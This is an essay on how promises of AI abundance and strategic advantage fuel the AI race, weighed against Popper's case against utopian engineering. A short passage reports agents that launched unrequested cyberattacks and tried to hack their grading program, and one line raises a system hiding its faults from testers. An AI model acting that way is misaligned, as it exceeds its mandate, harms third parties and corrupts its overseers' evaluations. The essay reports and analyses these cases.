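# Utopian promises of AI and the race to build it

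## What is promised, and what it means to race for it

Companies and governments justify building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with two large promises. One is that AI will end most disease, poverty or drudgery. The other is that the first state or bloc to build it will gain lasting military and economic superiority. People who want AI soon draw on both promises when somebody proposes to slow down, and their case usually comes to four steps:

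1. The prize is vast.
2. Delay forfeits the prize, or hands it to a rival.
3. So the risks of speed are worth bearing.
4. So restraint is wrong.

The prize is whatever an actor expects to gain by building advanced AI, or to avoid losing by building it before a rival does. Speakers often state only one or two of the steps and leave listeners to fill in the rest. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the AI industry slow down. The title of Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) states the second and fourth steps. The headline of Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) states the third almost exactly. In it, a critic sums up the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "Accept some bad things to get benefits of AI".

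### Abundance and advantage

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He writes that these two have long limited human progress, so with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

Amodei states the promise of strategic advantage most plainly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He imagines a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A state could assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacturing, ten million to weapons research, and so on. A country without such AI, or even one three years behind, might then be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. A lead that large, which lets its holder dominate all rivals, is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations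 on AI arms races* argues that the promise of this advantage fuels the AI arms race.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) questions the comparison. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in one model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

The two promises differ in whether everyone can enjoy them at once. A cure found in Boston works just as well in Chengdu, and sharing it makes nobody in Boston sicker. Military superiority, however, can belong to only one side. Delaying abundance hurts the people who die or stay poor while they wait, whether or not anybody else is building AI. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay threatens a strategic advantage only if a rival keeps going, since neither side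 would lose its place if both waited equally long. So a person who cares only about abundance has no reason to mind a rival's success, as long as the rival shares the results. Once a rival has verifiably stopped, there is little reason to hurry for the sake of advantage alone.

Everyone could share the abundance, but there is no guarantee that everyone will. In his June essay, Amodei warns of an economy stuck at very high growth and very high inequality, where the hard part is finding a way for all to benefit. He also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the economic benefits of AI among its members, deny chips to adversaries, and make staying outside steadily less attractive. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until it does, part of the abundance serves as a reward for joining, which makes the two promises harder to tell apart.

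Politicians blur it more thoroughly. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that the country is in a race for "global dominance" and that winning it will bring "a new era of human flourishing". This makes the flourishing depend on winning, so a good that could have gone to everyone becomes a prize for the winner. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprints a longer passage of the plan with comments. The passage lists new drugs, new materials and the deciphering of ancient scrolls, and then calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". It also quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. In a few paragraphs, the passage covers every step of the four-step argument except the third, which it leaves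 unstated. One of the commentators, Vivek Chilukuri, argues that a government that publicly seeks dominance will have trouble persuading its allies to depend on its technology.

Amodei joins the promises in one sentence of the September essay, where he writes that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. The combination is persuasive because the prospect of curing diseases can win over a listener who doubts the military case, and the threat from China can win over one who would happily wait ten years for the cures. But the same policy has to deliver both promises, and a policy that protects a national lead, such as withholding chips, may well slow the spread of the benefits.

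People take these promises seriously because of what AI can already do. As of December 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Amodei said in June that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In September he reported that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, chiefly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. These advances are not the end of disease or lasting military superiority, but they make both promises harder to dismiss as sales pitches, even though several of the people making those promises sell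 AI.

### Superintelligence, risk and restraint

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The word gained a second meaning in the United States on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the federal government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order the same day. As Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order applies to whatever US law already defines as AI, so it changes only the category's name. Lauren Giella (2026) quotes that definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so a program that suggests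 films would qualify. When Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, he presumably had the older meaning in mind, which is also the one that gives the two promises their scale.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. Amodei's September essay bases its warning on what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their performance. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

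Arguments that set such a risk against a prize usually rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of a gain worth 100 and a 20% chance of a loss worth 500. Its expected value is 80 − 100 = −20, so someone deciding on that basis would reject it. If the gain rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the expected value becomes 800 − 100 = 700, and the project stays worthwhile until the chance of the loss passes two thirds. The third step of the argument relies on this effect. If the prize can grow without limit while the loss stays fixed, almost any risk short of certainty is worth taking by this measure.

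But the sum treats the 20% as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on how people build and govern the technology. If that is right, the useful comparison is between building fast and building carefully, and the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow from the third. Someone who badly wants the prize should also want better odds of living to collect it. A vast prize can therefore be a reason for restraint, depending on how much the extra time improves safety and who else is using that time.

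Restraint can mean a slowdown, which lowers the rate of progress; a pause, which stops progress for a set time; or a moratorium, which bans it until certain conditions hold. (In American politics, "moratorium" has also meant nearly the opposite, a ten-year bar on state regulation of AI that Congress removed from a budget bill in 2025.) The distinction matters in the November essay, where Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says in the next sentence that the industry needs to slow down. An objection to a pause, such as that China would carry on and overtake the United States, may have much less force against a slowdown small enough to preserve an American lead.

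### Races and stories about races

A race is a contest in which each side gives up caution for speed because it fears that another will finish first. A race narrative is the public claim, true or not, that such a contest is under way and that "we" must win it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both, including weaker safety precautions and a greater risk of conflict. It treats the narrative as partly true, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced ambitions to lead. But a narrative that starts out false can still do damage, because two governments will both race if each believes the other is racing.

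In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), of the research group AI Impacts, further distinguishes between acting as if in a race and having the incentives of one. A roomful of chess champions may play ferociously without being in a tournament, and people may hurry to build AI when hurrying is a poor move even for the selfish. This matters to Grace because people use "we have to win" to excuse doing great harm to others and giving up on coordination with rivals. Both excuses hold only if the incentives are those of a race, which people's behavior alone cannot establish.

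The race metaphor also implies a finish line. The space race had one, the Moon landing, and the Action Plan invokes that victory as its model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that AI has no such endpoint, and that weapons developed in one country have historically spread to others able to build them. If so, finishing first gives a country only a temporary advantage, which is much less than the strategic advantage promised.

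Some of those who spread the race narrative have a stake in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI is that China, rather than the West, "wins global dominance". If losing the race is the greatest risk, concern about risk becomes a reason to go faster. Much of the article rests on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it extends the 2018 work more than it independently confirms it. Other researchers have taken up the same theme. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, challenges the picture of AI as a zero-sum contest between the United States and China.

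AI companies compete for revenue, while states compete out of fear for their security. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The remedies also differ, because a national law can slow every company in the country at once but cannot slow a foreign government. Amodei's September plan therefore has one step for companies in democracies to coordinate, which in some cases would need government help to be legal, and another for coordination with authoritarian states. Speakers often conflate the two contests. Fear of China may be a reason for the United States to stay ahead, but it does not by itself give one American company a reason to cut corners to beat another.

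### Where the positions part

Four positions recur in the dispute.

- Critics hold that the promises themselves drive the race and excuse what companies do in it; Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, charges the companies with deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.
- Advocates of speed answer that every year of delay costs lives and wealth.
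- A third camp, with Andreessen and the Action Plan in it, puts the rival first: whatever the dangers of AI, a world in which China dominates it is worse.
- Amodei and others want democracies to build AI and keep their lead, but to spend some of that lead on going more slowly.

They divide over four questions.

- How much risk can a large prize justify, given the old worry, which the philosopher Karl Popper raised about plans for an ideal society, that a perfect goal excuses any means?
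- Does racing pay, even for the racers, when everyone wants the same prize?
- Is China in fact after that prize, or after something else?
- Does talk of prizes and rivals change what governments and companies decide, as it may have in autumn 2026, when the White House's terms to the AI companies, in the summary of Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves"?

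## Popper's argument that a perfect goal excuses any means

The worry that a perfect goal can excuse any means is much older than AI. Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher of science, developed its best-known modern version in opposition to fascism. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand, and it was one of two works he called his "war effort", as William Gorton recounts in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Chapter 9 contains the longer version of the argument, with Plato as its main target. *Utopia and Violence*, an address Popper gave in Brussels in June 1947, is shorter but covers force in more detail.

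Popper argues that people who set out to build a perfect society will come to need force, however kind they are, and that the perfection of the goal will give them an excuse for using it. He himself writes in chapter 9 that no end could ever justify all means.

### From an ideal to violence

Popper starts from reasoning that most people would accept. An action is rational if it makes good use of the available means to some end. So a rational politician should first work out the ultimate end, an ideal state, and then plan a route to it, because otherwise any step might lead the wrong way. Acting on this reasoning is what Popper calls utopian engineering: remaking society as a whole to fit a blueprint of the ideal. He finds the reasoning "all too attractive" and sets out to show where it leads. His argument comes to five claims:

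1. Reasoning alone cannot settle which ultimate end is right.
2. So people with rival ideals must win each other over or crush each other.
3. The ideal is far off, so its builders must hold power for a long time and silence their critics.
4. The living bear the costs, and later generations get the benefits.
5. Nobody can correct a change to the whole of society by trial and error.

Popper remarks that physics cannot determine whether a scientist should build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb. Social science cannot determine which society is ideal either. Popper still thinks people can argue usefully about ends, and he points out that he is doing so in the address. His case requires only that such arguments sometimes fail, as they do with a man who loves violence and answers with a bullet.

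Disagreement about ends is usually harmless. Neighbors with quite different ideas of a good life can live on the same street for decades. It becomes a problem when one blueprint has to govern everybody, because nobody can build a single society to two plans. Popper compares the quarrel to a religious one and concludes that the utopian "must win over, or else crush" the competition. "Must" is too strong, because he shows only that no method guarantees persuasion will succeed, which supports a claim about what tends to happen when everything is at stake.

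The problem gets worse over time because building an ideal society takes longer than one leader's life, and people's ideas change along the way, especially during upheaval. If the successors want something else, the steps already taken may lead away from the new goal, and everyone who suffered for the old one will have suffered for nothing. To prevent this, the builders have to stop ideas from changing, which takes propaganda and suppression. Chapter 9 adds a problem of information. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for years, so the planners learn to ignore complaints, reasonable and unreasonable alike. Even a benevolent dictator then can't find out whether his measures are working. This may be the best passage in the chapter because the argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives.

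Popper's claim about generations bears most directly on whether the size of a prize matters. He denies that the misery of one generation may serve as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, and he adds that neither greater promised happiness nor a larger number of future generations improves the argument. He gives two kinds of reason. One is a regress: whoever sacrifices this generation for the next has the same grounds for sacrificing the next for the one after, so no generation ever receives the promised happiness. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single sacrifice, such as paying for a city's first sewers, can leave every later generation better off without being repeated.

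His other reason, given in a note to chapter 9, is that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He would therefore replace the greatest happiness of the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all, a view now usually called negative utilitarianism. On this view, one person's pleasure can't cancel another's pain, so the happiness of a utopia, however great, can't outweigh the suffering caused to reach it. Popper admits that rational argument can't fully settle the matter. Anyone who thinks a very large good can outweigh a small harm will reject his premise.

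Popper argues that people have to learn how institutions work by trial and error, changing one at a time so that they can adjust it to the others and see their mistakes while the mistakes are still small. If they change everything at once, they can't tell what caused what. He considers the objection that mechanical engineers design whole factories in advance. He answers that they can do this because they and their predecessors have already made many small mistakes, and that even then the method works only within the range of that experience. He also takes up Plato's suggestion that the founders of an ideal city should begin with a clean canvas by sending everyone older than ten into the country. He objects that the founders and their standards of decency are themselves part of the society they propose to wipe away.

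Some of these claims can hold without the others. If everyone agreed on the ideal, nobody would need to crush a rival, and the first two claims would no longer apply. But mistakes would still be hard to correct, even if everyone had freely chosen the utopia.

### When Popper allows bad means

Popper was no pacifist about means. In a long note to chapter 9 he asks when a good end might justify a bad act, and he breaks the problem into three questions:

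- Will the act really bring about the end? The act comes first and its harm is usually the more certain of the two, so people should be very suspicious of their own confidence that the good result will follow.
- If it will, is the harm smaller than the one it prevents? Most people accept that a surgeon may cut off a limb to save a life. But some other means might do the job at a lower price, and a person who volunteers to suffer for others is in a different position from one who volunteers other people.
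- What happens afterwards? The "end" is hardly ever the end of the matter. A powerful new weapon may win a war and then cause fresh trouble, so the comparison should be between everything that follows from one course of action and everything that follows from the other.

In the main text, Popper adds that a fairly concrete and achievable end may justify temporary measures that a more distant ideal never could. So he does weigh consequences, but he objects to letting a remote and splendid one decide which means are justified.

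### Berlin's version

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, made the point about means more directly than Popper did. In his essay "The Pursuit of the Ideal", which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books dates to 1988, Berlin writes that if somebody really believes a final solution to human problems is possible, then "surely no cost would be too high to obtain it". The reviewer finds slight wistfulness in Berlin's rejection of utopia, which had attracted him when he was young.

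Popper's argument differs from Berlin's, though people often confuse the two. Berlin argues that if the reward is happiness for everyone for ever, a believer will accept any number of deaths to reach it. Popper reasons mostly from disagreement and ignorance, and his utopians could turn violent over a fairly modest ideal, as long as it was distant and covered everybody. Berlin also held that great values such as liberty and equality conflict, so no society could have all of them in full, whereas Popper says explicitly that he is not claiming that ideals can't come true. Berlin's reasoning therefore applies to a promise about AI only if the promise is close to limitless, while Popper's might apply to a smaller one.

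### Piecemeal engineering

Popper's alternative is piecemeal engineering, meaning reform in small, reversible steps aimed at identifiable evils. His examples in chapter 9 are health insurance, arbitration courts, budgeting against depressions and school reform. If one goes wrong, it does not do very much damage and is not very hard to fix. He hopes that politicians who work this way might even start looking for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away.

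Popper also expects less fighting over efforts to relieve suffering than over plans for an ideal society. The hungry and the sick can say what is wrong with their lives, and few people would want to change places with them, so it is fairly easy to agree that hunger and sickness are bad. Nobody can give such evidence about an ideal society. In the address, Popper wants governments to attack poverty with a minimum income and disease with hospitals and schools of medicine. He insists on doing this "by direct means" rather than by working toward a distant society in which such evils no longer occur.

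Most of chapter 9 was already in a lecture that Popper wrote in 1940. A programmer reposted it on a mostly technical blog in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022), partly to criticize people in software who want to tear things down and build perfection. Applying the text to software is fair, because Popper's case against the clean canvas is also a case against throwing away a working program whose many small repairs record what its programmers have learned.

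A piecemeal engineer can keep an ideal society in mind, and Popper says in a note that piecemeal reform can be bold, provided that its complexity keeps pace with experience. He thought that creating institutions to prevent armed aggression between states, backed by an international police force, was "not even a very difficult problem". This is surprising because he had just warned against sweeping change, and it makes his two kinds of engineering harder to tell apart.

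### Objections to Popper

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse attacked Popper in the magazine *Partisan Review*, in an article called *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959). He was reviewing a different book by Popper, *The Poverty of Historicism*, which is mainly about historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. But Popper thought that historicists and utopians were usually allies, so a good part of the review also bears on his argument about utopia.

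Marcuse complains that "utopian" has become a term of political defamation. He argues that industrial civilization can now do most of what people once called utopian, and that those who like things as they are have an interest in calling the rest impossible. An AI company could use this argument almost word for word, since a machine that cures most diseases would have sounded utopian in 1959. But it doesn't answer chapter 9 or the address, because Popper is objecting to a method of pursuing ideals. He says in both that many supposedly impossible ideals have come true, including civil peace.

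Marcuse also accuses Popper of constructing the theory he attacks, because Marx never drew up a blueprint of an ideal society. This is a problem for anyone who defines utopianism by its blueprints. But in chapter 9 Popper already grants that Marx rejected the rational planning of institutions, and criticizes him instead for the "sweep" of wanting to transform the whole social world at once. Popper's criticism can therefore apply to a movement that has no blueprint, which matters for AI.

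Marcuse's arguments about gradual reform are stronger. He asks whether liberals have an "inexorable" law of their own, the law of the market, which is supposed to harmonize private interests with the general welfare. He also argues that modern economies are so tightly connected that an effective piecemeal reform can affect the whole structure of society. He adds that the lines between truth and propaganda, and between war and peace, have blurred under pluralist institutions and gradualist policies too.

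Gorton points out that Popper rejected unrestrained capitalism and wanted the state to protect the economically weak from the economically strong, which answers the concern about the market. Popper says much less about connectedness. If small steps can add up to a transformation that nobody chose, then taking small steps protects people only when the harm shows early enough for them to change course.

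It is also unclear how small a piecemeal step has to be. In a master's thesis, *Into the Practical Application of Piecemeal Social Engineering*, Leão (2015) grants that the idea is vague but defends the vagueness as intentional, since a set of rules for piecemeal reform would start to resemble a blueprint. This defense keeps Popper consistent but doesn't help anyone apply the distinction. Popper himself had trouble applying it. According to Gorton, when Popper wrote the book, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. Gorton partly attributes this to Popper's sympathy for the Russian Revolution at the time, and notes that the outside world did not yet know the worst.

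Chapter 9 still offers a usable test if we judge a reform by how much damage it would do if it went wrong and how hard it would be to undo, rather than by its size. Size alone doesn't determine whether a reform passes.

Popper is probably right that people agree more readily about evils than about ideals, but modest reforms, such as a better unemployment office, don't inspire enthusiasm. Leão calls this the motivation problem and thinks it is worst in times of crisis, when a utopian blueprint is most alluring. She replies that open societies also have an ideal, a tradition of liberty that lets many people follow their own private blueprints side by side. This ideal may well inspire people who have time to reflect on it, but it seems unlikely to appeal to somebody who is ill more than the promise of a cure does.

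Other philosophers accept both an ideal society and gradual reform. John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), used the phrase "realistic utopia" for an ideal that extends what people think is politically possible while taking human beings as they are. Popper could accept much of this, because his piecemeal engineer may have an ideal as long as it doesn't justify rebuilding everything. A defender of realistic utopias will still say that without some picture of a better society, a reformer can't tell which repairs lead towards one. Popper replies that when the ideal is very distant, it can be hard to say whether a given step went towards it or away from it.

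### How far the argument fits AI

Popper's concern about irreversibility is the part of his argument that applies best to AI. A parliament can repeal a tax that turns out badly, but after a loss of control, by definition, nobody can stop the AI systems involved, so there is no second attempt. A step that leads to a loss of control is not piecemeal when measured by the damage and the difficulty of undoing it, even if it looked modest to the company that took it.

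AI companies might answer that they are exemplary piecemeal engineers. They release a system, see what goes wrong, fix it and build the next one. They have a point. The swarm incident that Amodei described in September did little damage, and Popper wanted people to learn from mistakes of that kind. But as Popper remarked about factories, experience supports a large design only within the range of that experience. If a superintelligence is much like today's systems, only better, then the lessons carry over. If it differs in ways that matter, for instance because it can hide its faults from the people testing it, then the first real test takes place at full scale. Much of the dispute about AI risk is over which of these is true, and Popper's argument can't settle it.

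Trial and error also requires enough time to learn from each step. Leão observes that a reform takes time to show results, and that the evil it targets may get worse in the meantime, so governments may intervene more than they should. When a new generation of AI arrives before anyone has understood the last one, the people in charge are no longer doing trial and error, even if each release is only a small step.

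Society-wide change is a less clear sign that a project is utopian. Plentiful machine intelligence would change work, war and science at the same time, which would make causes hard to trace. But electricity also changed nearly everything, without a utopian in charge, so broad change makes a project utopian only if it comes with damage that people can't undo.

Anyone who defends present risks by pointing to the future generations who will enjoy the results is making the argument that Popper rejected. Many promoters of AI instead talk about patients who are alive now, and Altman expects abundance in the 2030s. If most of the people who bear the risk could also live to see the reward, the complaint about sacrificing one generation to another is much weaker. Popper's allowance for concrete and achievable ends might even help the promoters, though it also gives anyone promising a benefit a reason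 to say it will come soon.

The abundance promise also aims at the right sort of target by Popper's standards, since disease and poverty are on his list of concrete evils, but its method is open to his criticism. Training a system to design a drug for one disease fights that disease directly, whereas a company that builds a superintelligence in the hope that it will then cure everything is taking the indirect route Popper warned against, even if it sincerely cares about the sick. People who promote AI often describe the two projects together, but progress on the first is little evidence that the second is safe.

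Other parts of Popper's argument hardly apply to AI. Its promoters seldom have a blueprint, so there are few rival ideals to crush. Altman, for example, promises plentiful intelligence and energy but leaves people to decide what to do with them. Companies and governments in the race mostly want the same things, such as money and security, and quarrel over who gets them. Popper treats clashes of interests separately from clashes of opinion, and says the peaceful way to resolve them is compromise. He gives an arms race as an example of a strain so intolerable that the parties may have to settle the underlying dispute somehow. Still, given what he says about Marx, the lack of a blueprint is not a complete defense, because a company can aim to transform the whole social world without knowing what it will look like afterwards.

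Promoters also act mostly through markets. Customers choose to buy, critics publish what they like, and nobody is banished, as Plato proposed for everyone over ten, so the prediction that the builders will silence their opponents mostly doesn't fit. Popper's problem of information returns in another form. Companies hear quickly from unhappy customers, but people who have never used a chatbot also bear the risk of a loss of control, and they have no purchase to withhold. Critics such as Torres object that these people haven't consented to that risk. Gorton explains that Popper's safeguard against bad rulers is an election that removes them without bloodshed. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, but they can elect people who will regulate it, which is slower and works only if regulation can keep up.

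Those who believe the strategic-advantage promise mainly want to avoid a world in which a rival dominates, so the promise is not utopian in Popper's sense and belongs with his questions about the lesser evil. His recent example was the Allies, who developed new weapons out of fear of Nazism and used them after its defeat. Popper called this the greatest victory of the spirit of Hitlerism. Whether or not he was right, the example shows that a weapon built against a rival still exists after the rival is gone.

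### The same charge against those who would stop AI

People who want to stop AI also have a goal of nearly unlimited value. If the technology might kill everyone, almost any measure that prevents this can seem justified, including worldwide surveillance or the use of force. Nick Bostrom, in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), considered whether inventions that let a few people destroy civilization might call for constant monitoring of everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium on AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Berlin's reasoning applies to preventing a catastrophe as well as to gaining a paradise.

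A defender of such measures can reply that Popper told people to fight evils, and that extinction is the greatest evil. Hardly anyone favors extinction, so there are no rival ideals to suppress, as there are in utopian politics. But this only partly answers Popper, because he considered an evil concrete when people are suffering from it now and can describe it to others. People know of extinction by AI only from arguments, and they disagree about how likely it is, even when they agree about how bad it would be.

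Popper's suspicion of confident predictions applies strongly to a system for watching everyone, which would do harm from the first day to prevent a disaster that might never have come. In the notes to chapter 9, he calls skepticism about one's own theories of cause and effect one of the most important moral duties, especially when the immediate result of acting on them is evil. The builders of AI also rely on a theory of cause and effect, that things will turn out fine, but the immediate results of their work are mostly pleasant, so this rule constrains them less. Popper framed it with lies, civil wars and revolutions in mind, where the harm comes first. It is a poor guide to a technology whose benefits come first and whose worst harm, if it happens, comes later and all at once, and his concern with correcting mistakes is more useful there.

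Some people who would stop AI also appeal to the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives. Popper grants every generation an equal right to be considered, but he would not let the number of future people justify misery now, whether they are the citizens of a utopia or the survivors of a danger. He remarks in the address that humanity's ultimate future can be nothing more splendid than its extinction. He thinks our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next, and a disaster that killed both would be bad enough to justify serious precautions.

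How long the precautions last also matters. People can lift a pause when its term ends, and if it turns out to have been unnecessary, they have lost some time and delayed some cures. A worldwide moratorium that lasts until somebody proves AI safe could go on indefinitely. Its enforcers would need great power throughout, and their successors might want that power for other purposes. Popper's warning that powerful interests attach themselves to a grand plan applies to inspectors as much as to AI companies.

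Popper still accepted some enforcement. In a note to chapter 9, written mostly during the war, he proposed a plan for disarming a defeated aggressor that was meant to be harsh on the state but lenient on its people. An international body would permanently take over the fringe of the country, including its coast and its main sources of coal, steel and water power. Citizens could still use the harbors and raw materials for ordinary business if they invited international inspectors. The supply would stop at once if there was reason to suspect military use, and the suspects would have to submit to a thorough investigation and offer guarantees. Courts of appeal would protect the population from exploitation.

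The plan is drastic, and he meant it for a country that had just lost a war, so it would not easily apply to a rival that has attacked nobody. Still, it shows how he thought force could be limited: by targeting a specific danger, controlling a few physical inputs, and letting those under inspection appeal. An agreement to monitor the large stocks of chips needed to train advanced AI would be much closer to his plan than an agreement to monitor everybody's computer.

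In the same note, Popper writes that police have made crime comparatively unimportant within states without stamping it out, and that an international force should not expect to do better against war. He blames the League of Nations' failure to act over Manchuria largely on a feeling that the League existed to end all wars and not to fight them. An organization whose job was to make an AI catastrophe much less likely could at some point decide that it had done enough, but if its job was to make one impossible, it could always cite the remaining risk as a reason for another power.

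## The case that promises of AI drive the race

Many critics of the AI companies claim that the promises of AI caused the race, and that without them it would be slower or wouldn't exist. If they are right, people who repeat the promise of strategic advantage are helping to create the rivals they fear. This claim about cause is different from Popper's question, which was what people will excuse for the sake of a splendid goal.

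### From a promise to a race

A company that expects to sell somewhat better software can raise money in proportion to what software earns. If investors believe it will build a machine able to do any job, there is no obvious limit to what it can ask for, and it can tell talented graduates that no other work matters as much. O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, that the future then "narrows to match the prediction", as researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join the big laboratories because the money is there.

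The prediction also makes coming second seem worse. Scott Alexander points out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that the United States doesn't make car policy in order to win a "car race" against China. A country that comes second in cars sells fewer cars. Coming second in AI is intolerable only to someone who expects the winner to gain something lasting. Alexander thinks many people picked up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists, who want to use technology to go far beyond human limits, without examining the assumption behind it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who accept this assumption could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

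Once people see AI as a race, caution looks like helping the other side. In 2026 Senator Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, replied that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, observes that people who assume AI is a race have little room to ask whether winning it would be good for everyone.

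Each side's hurry then confirms the other side's fears. CNAS (2019) argued that countries should worry less about falling behind than about the perception of a race making everyone rush out unsafe systems. Transformer reports that the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it illustrates the loop that critics describe, which can arise without bad faith on either side.

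The argument that promises of AI drive the race doesn't depend on the promises being false, since a true promise can start a race at least as easily as a false one. Critics often say they are false as well. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, as a myth that hides how shallow current models are. AI's recent results in mathematics make that claim harder to defend.

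### The 2018 warning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the first careful statement of the argument in a paper that shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics. They thought that talk of a race could do harm even without a real race, because it makes safety and ethics look like obstacles to winning. Thilo Hagendorff, who drew on their paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), warned that developers might drop such considerations as "impediments". A real race adds corner-cutting and the risk of conflict. If somebody wins, whoever controls the technology gains great power, even if the technology works perfectly.

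As a remedy, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to take some responsibility for the story, and to present AI as something countries could develop together for the common good. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published a year later, Ó hÉigeartaigh raised more concrete possibilities, including a joint project to build AGI and a global agreement to share its benefits. He also noted, with the comment "Beliefs matter", that the dynamics might change once AGI seemed imminent, since people might then think there was no room for many winners.

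An agreement to share the benefits of AI would remove one reason to race, but would do much less to reduce the hope of military superiority. Changing how people describe AI will help only to the extent that those descriptions were driving the race. The 2018 paper assesses what might happen, so it can't show how much of the later race came from the rhetoric.

### A family of utopian movements

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, asked in a 2024 paper why anybody was trying to build AGI in the first place. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read what leading figures in the field had written, used investigative reporting to follow money between organizations, and consulted histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the race grew out of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell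 TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism, which wants to enhance people radically through technology.
- Extropianism, its first organized version, from around 1990.
- Singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to race past the human kind fairly soon.
- Cosmism, which wants to spread transformed minds through space.
- Rationalism, a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky to help people reason better.
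- Effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics.

Gebru and Torres say that these movements share an ancestry, many members, and an expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. They also trace transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenicists and accuse the movements of keeping some of the old discriminatory attitudes. That charge is serious, but it is separate from the claim that the movements drive the race to build AI, because a movement's ancestry doesn't determine whether it had a part in starting the race.

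Torres, a former longtermist, said in Truthdig's 2023 discussion *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they left the movement partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. Many of these had combined a vision of paradise with a habit of weighing harms against benefits, and Torres asked what means would then be "off the table". Torres was applying Berlin's worry to a movement that includes billionaires.

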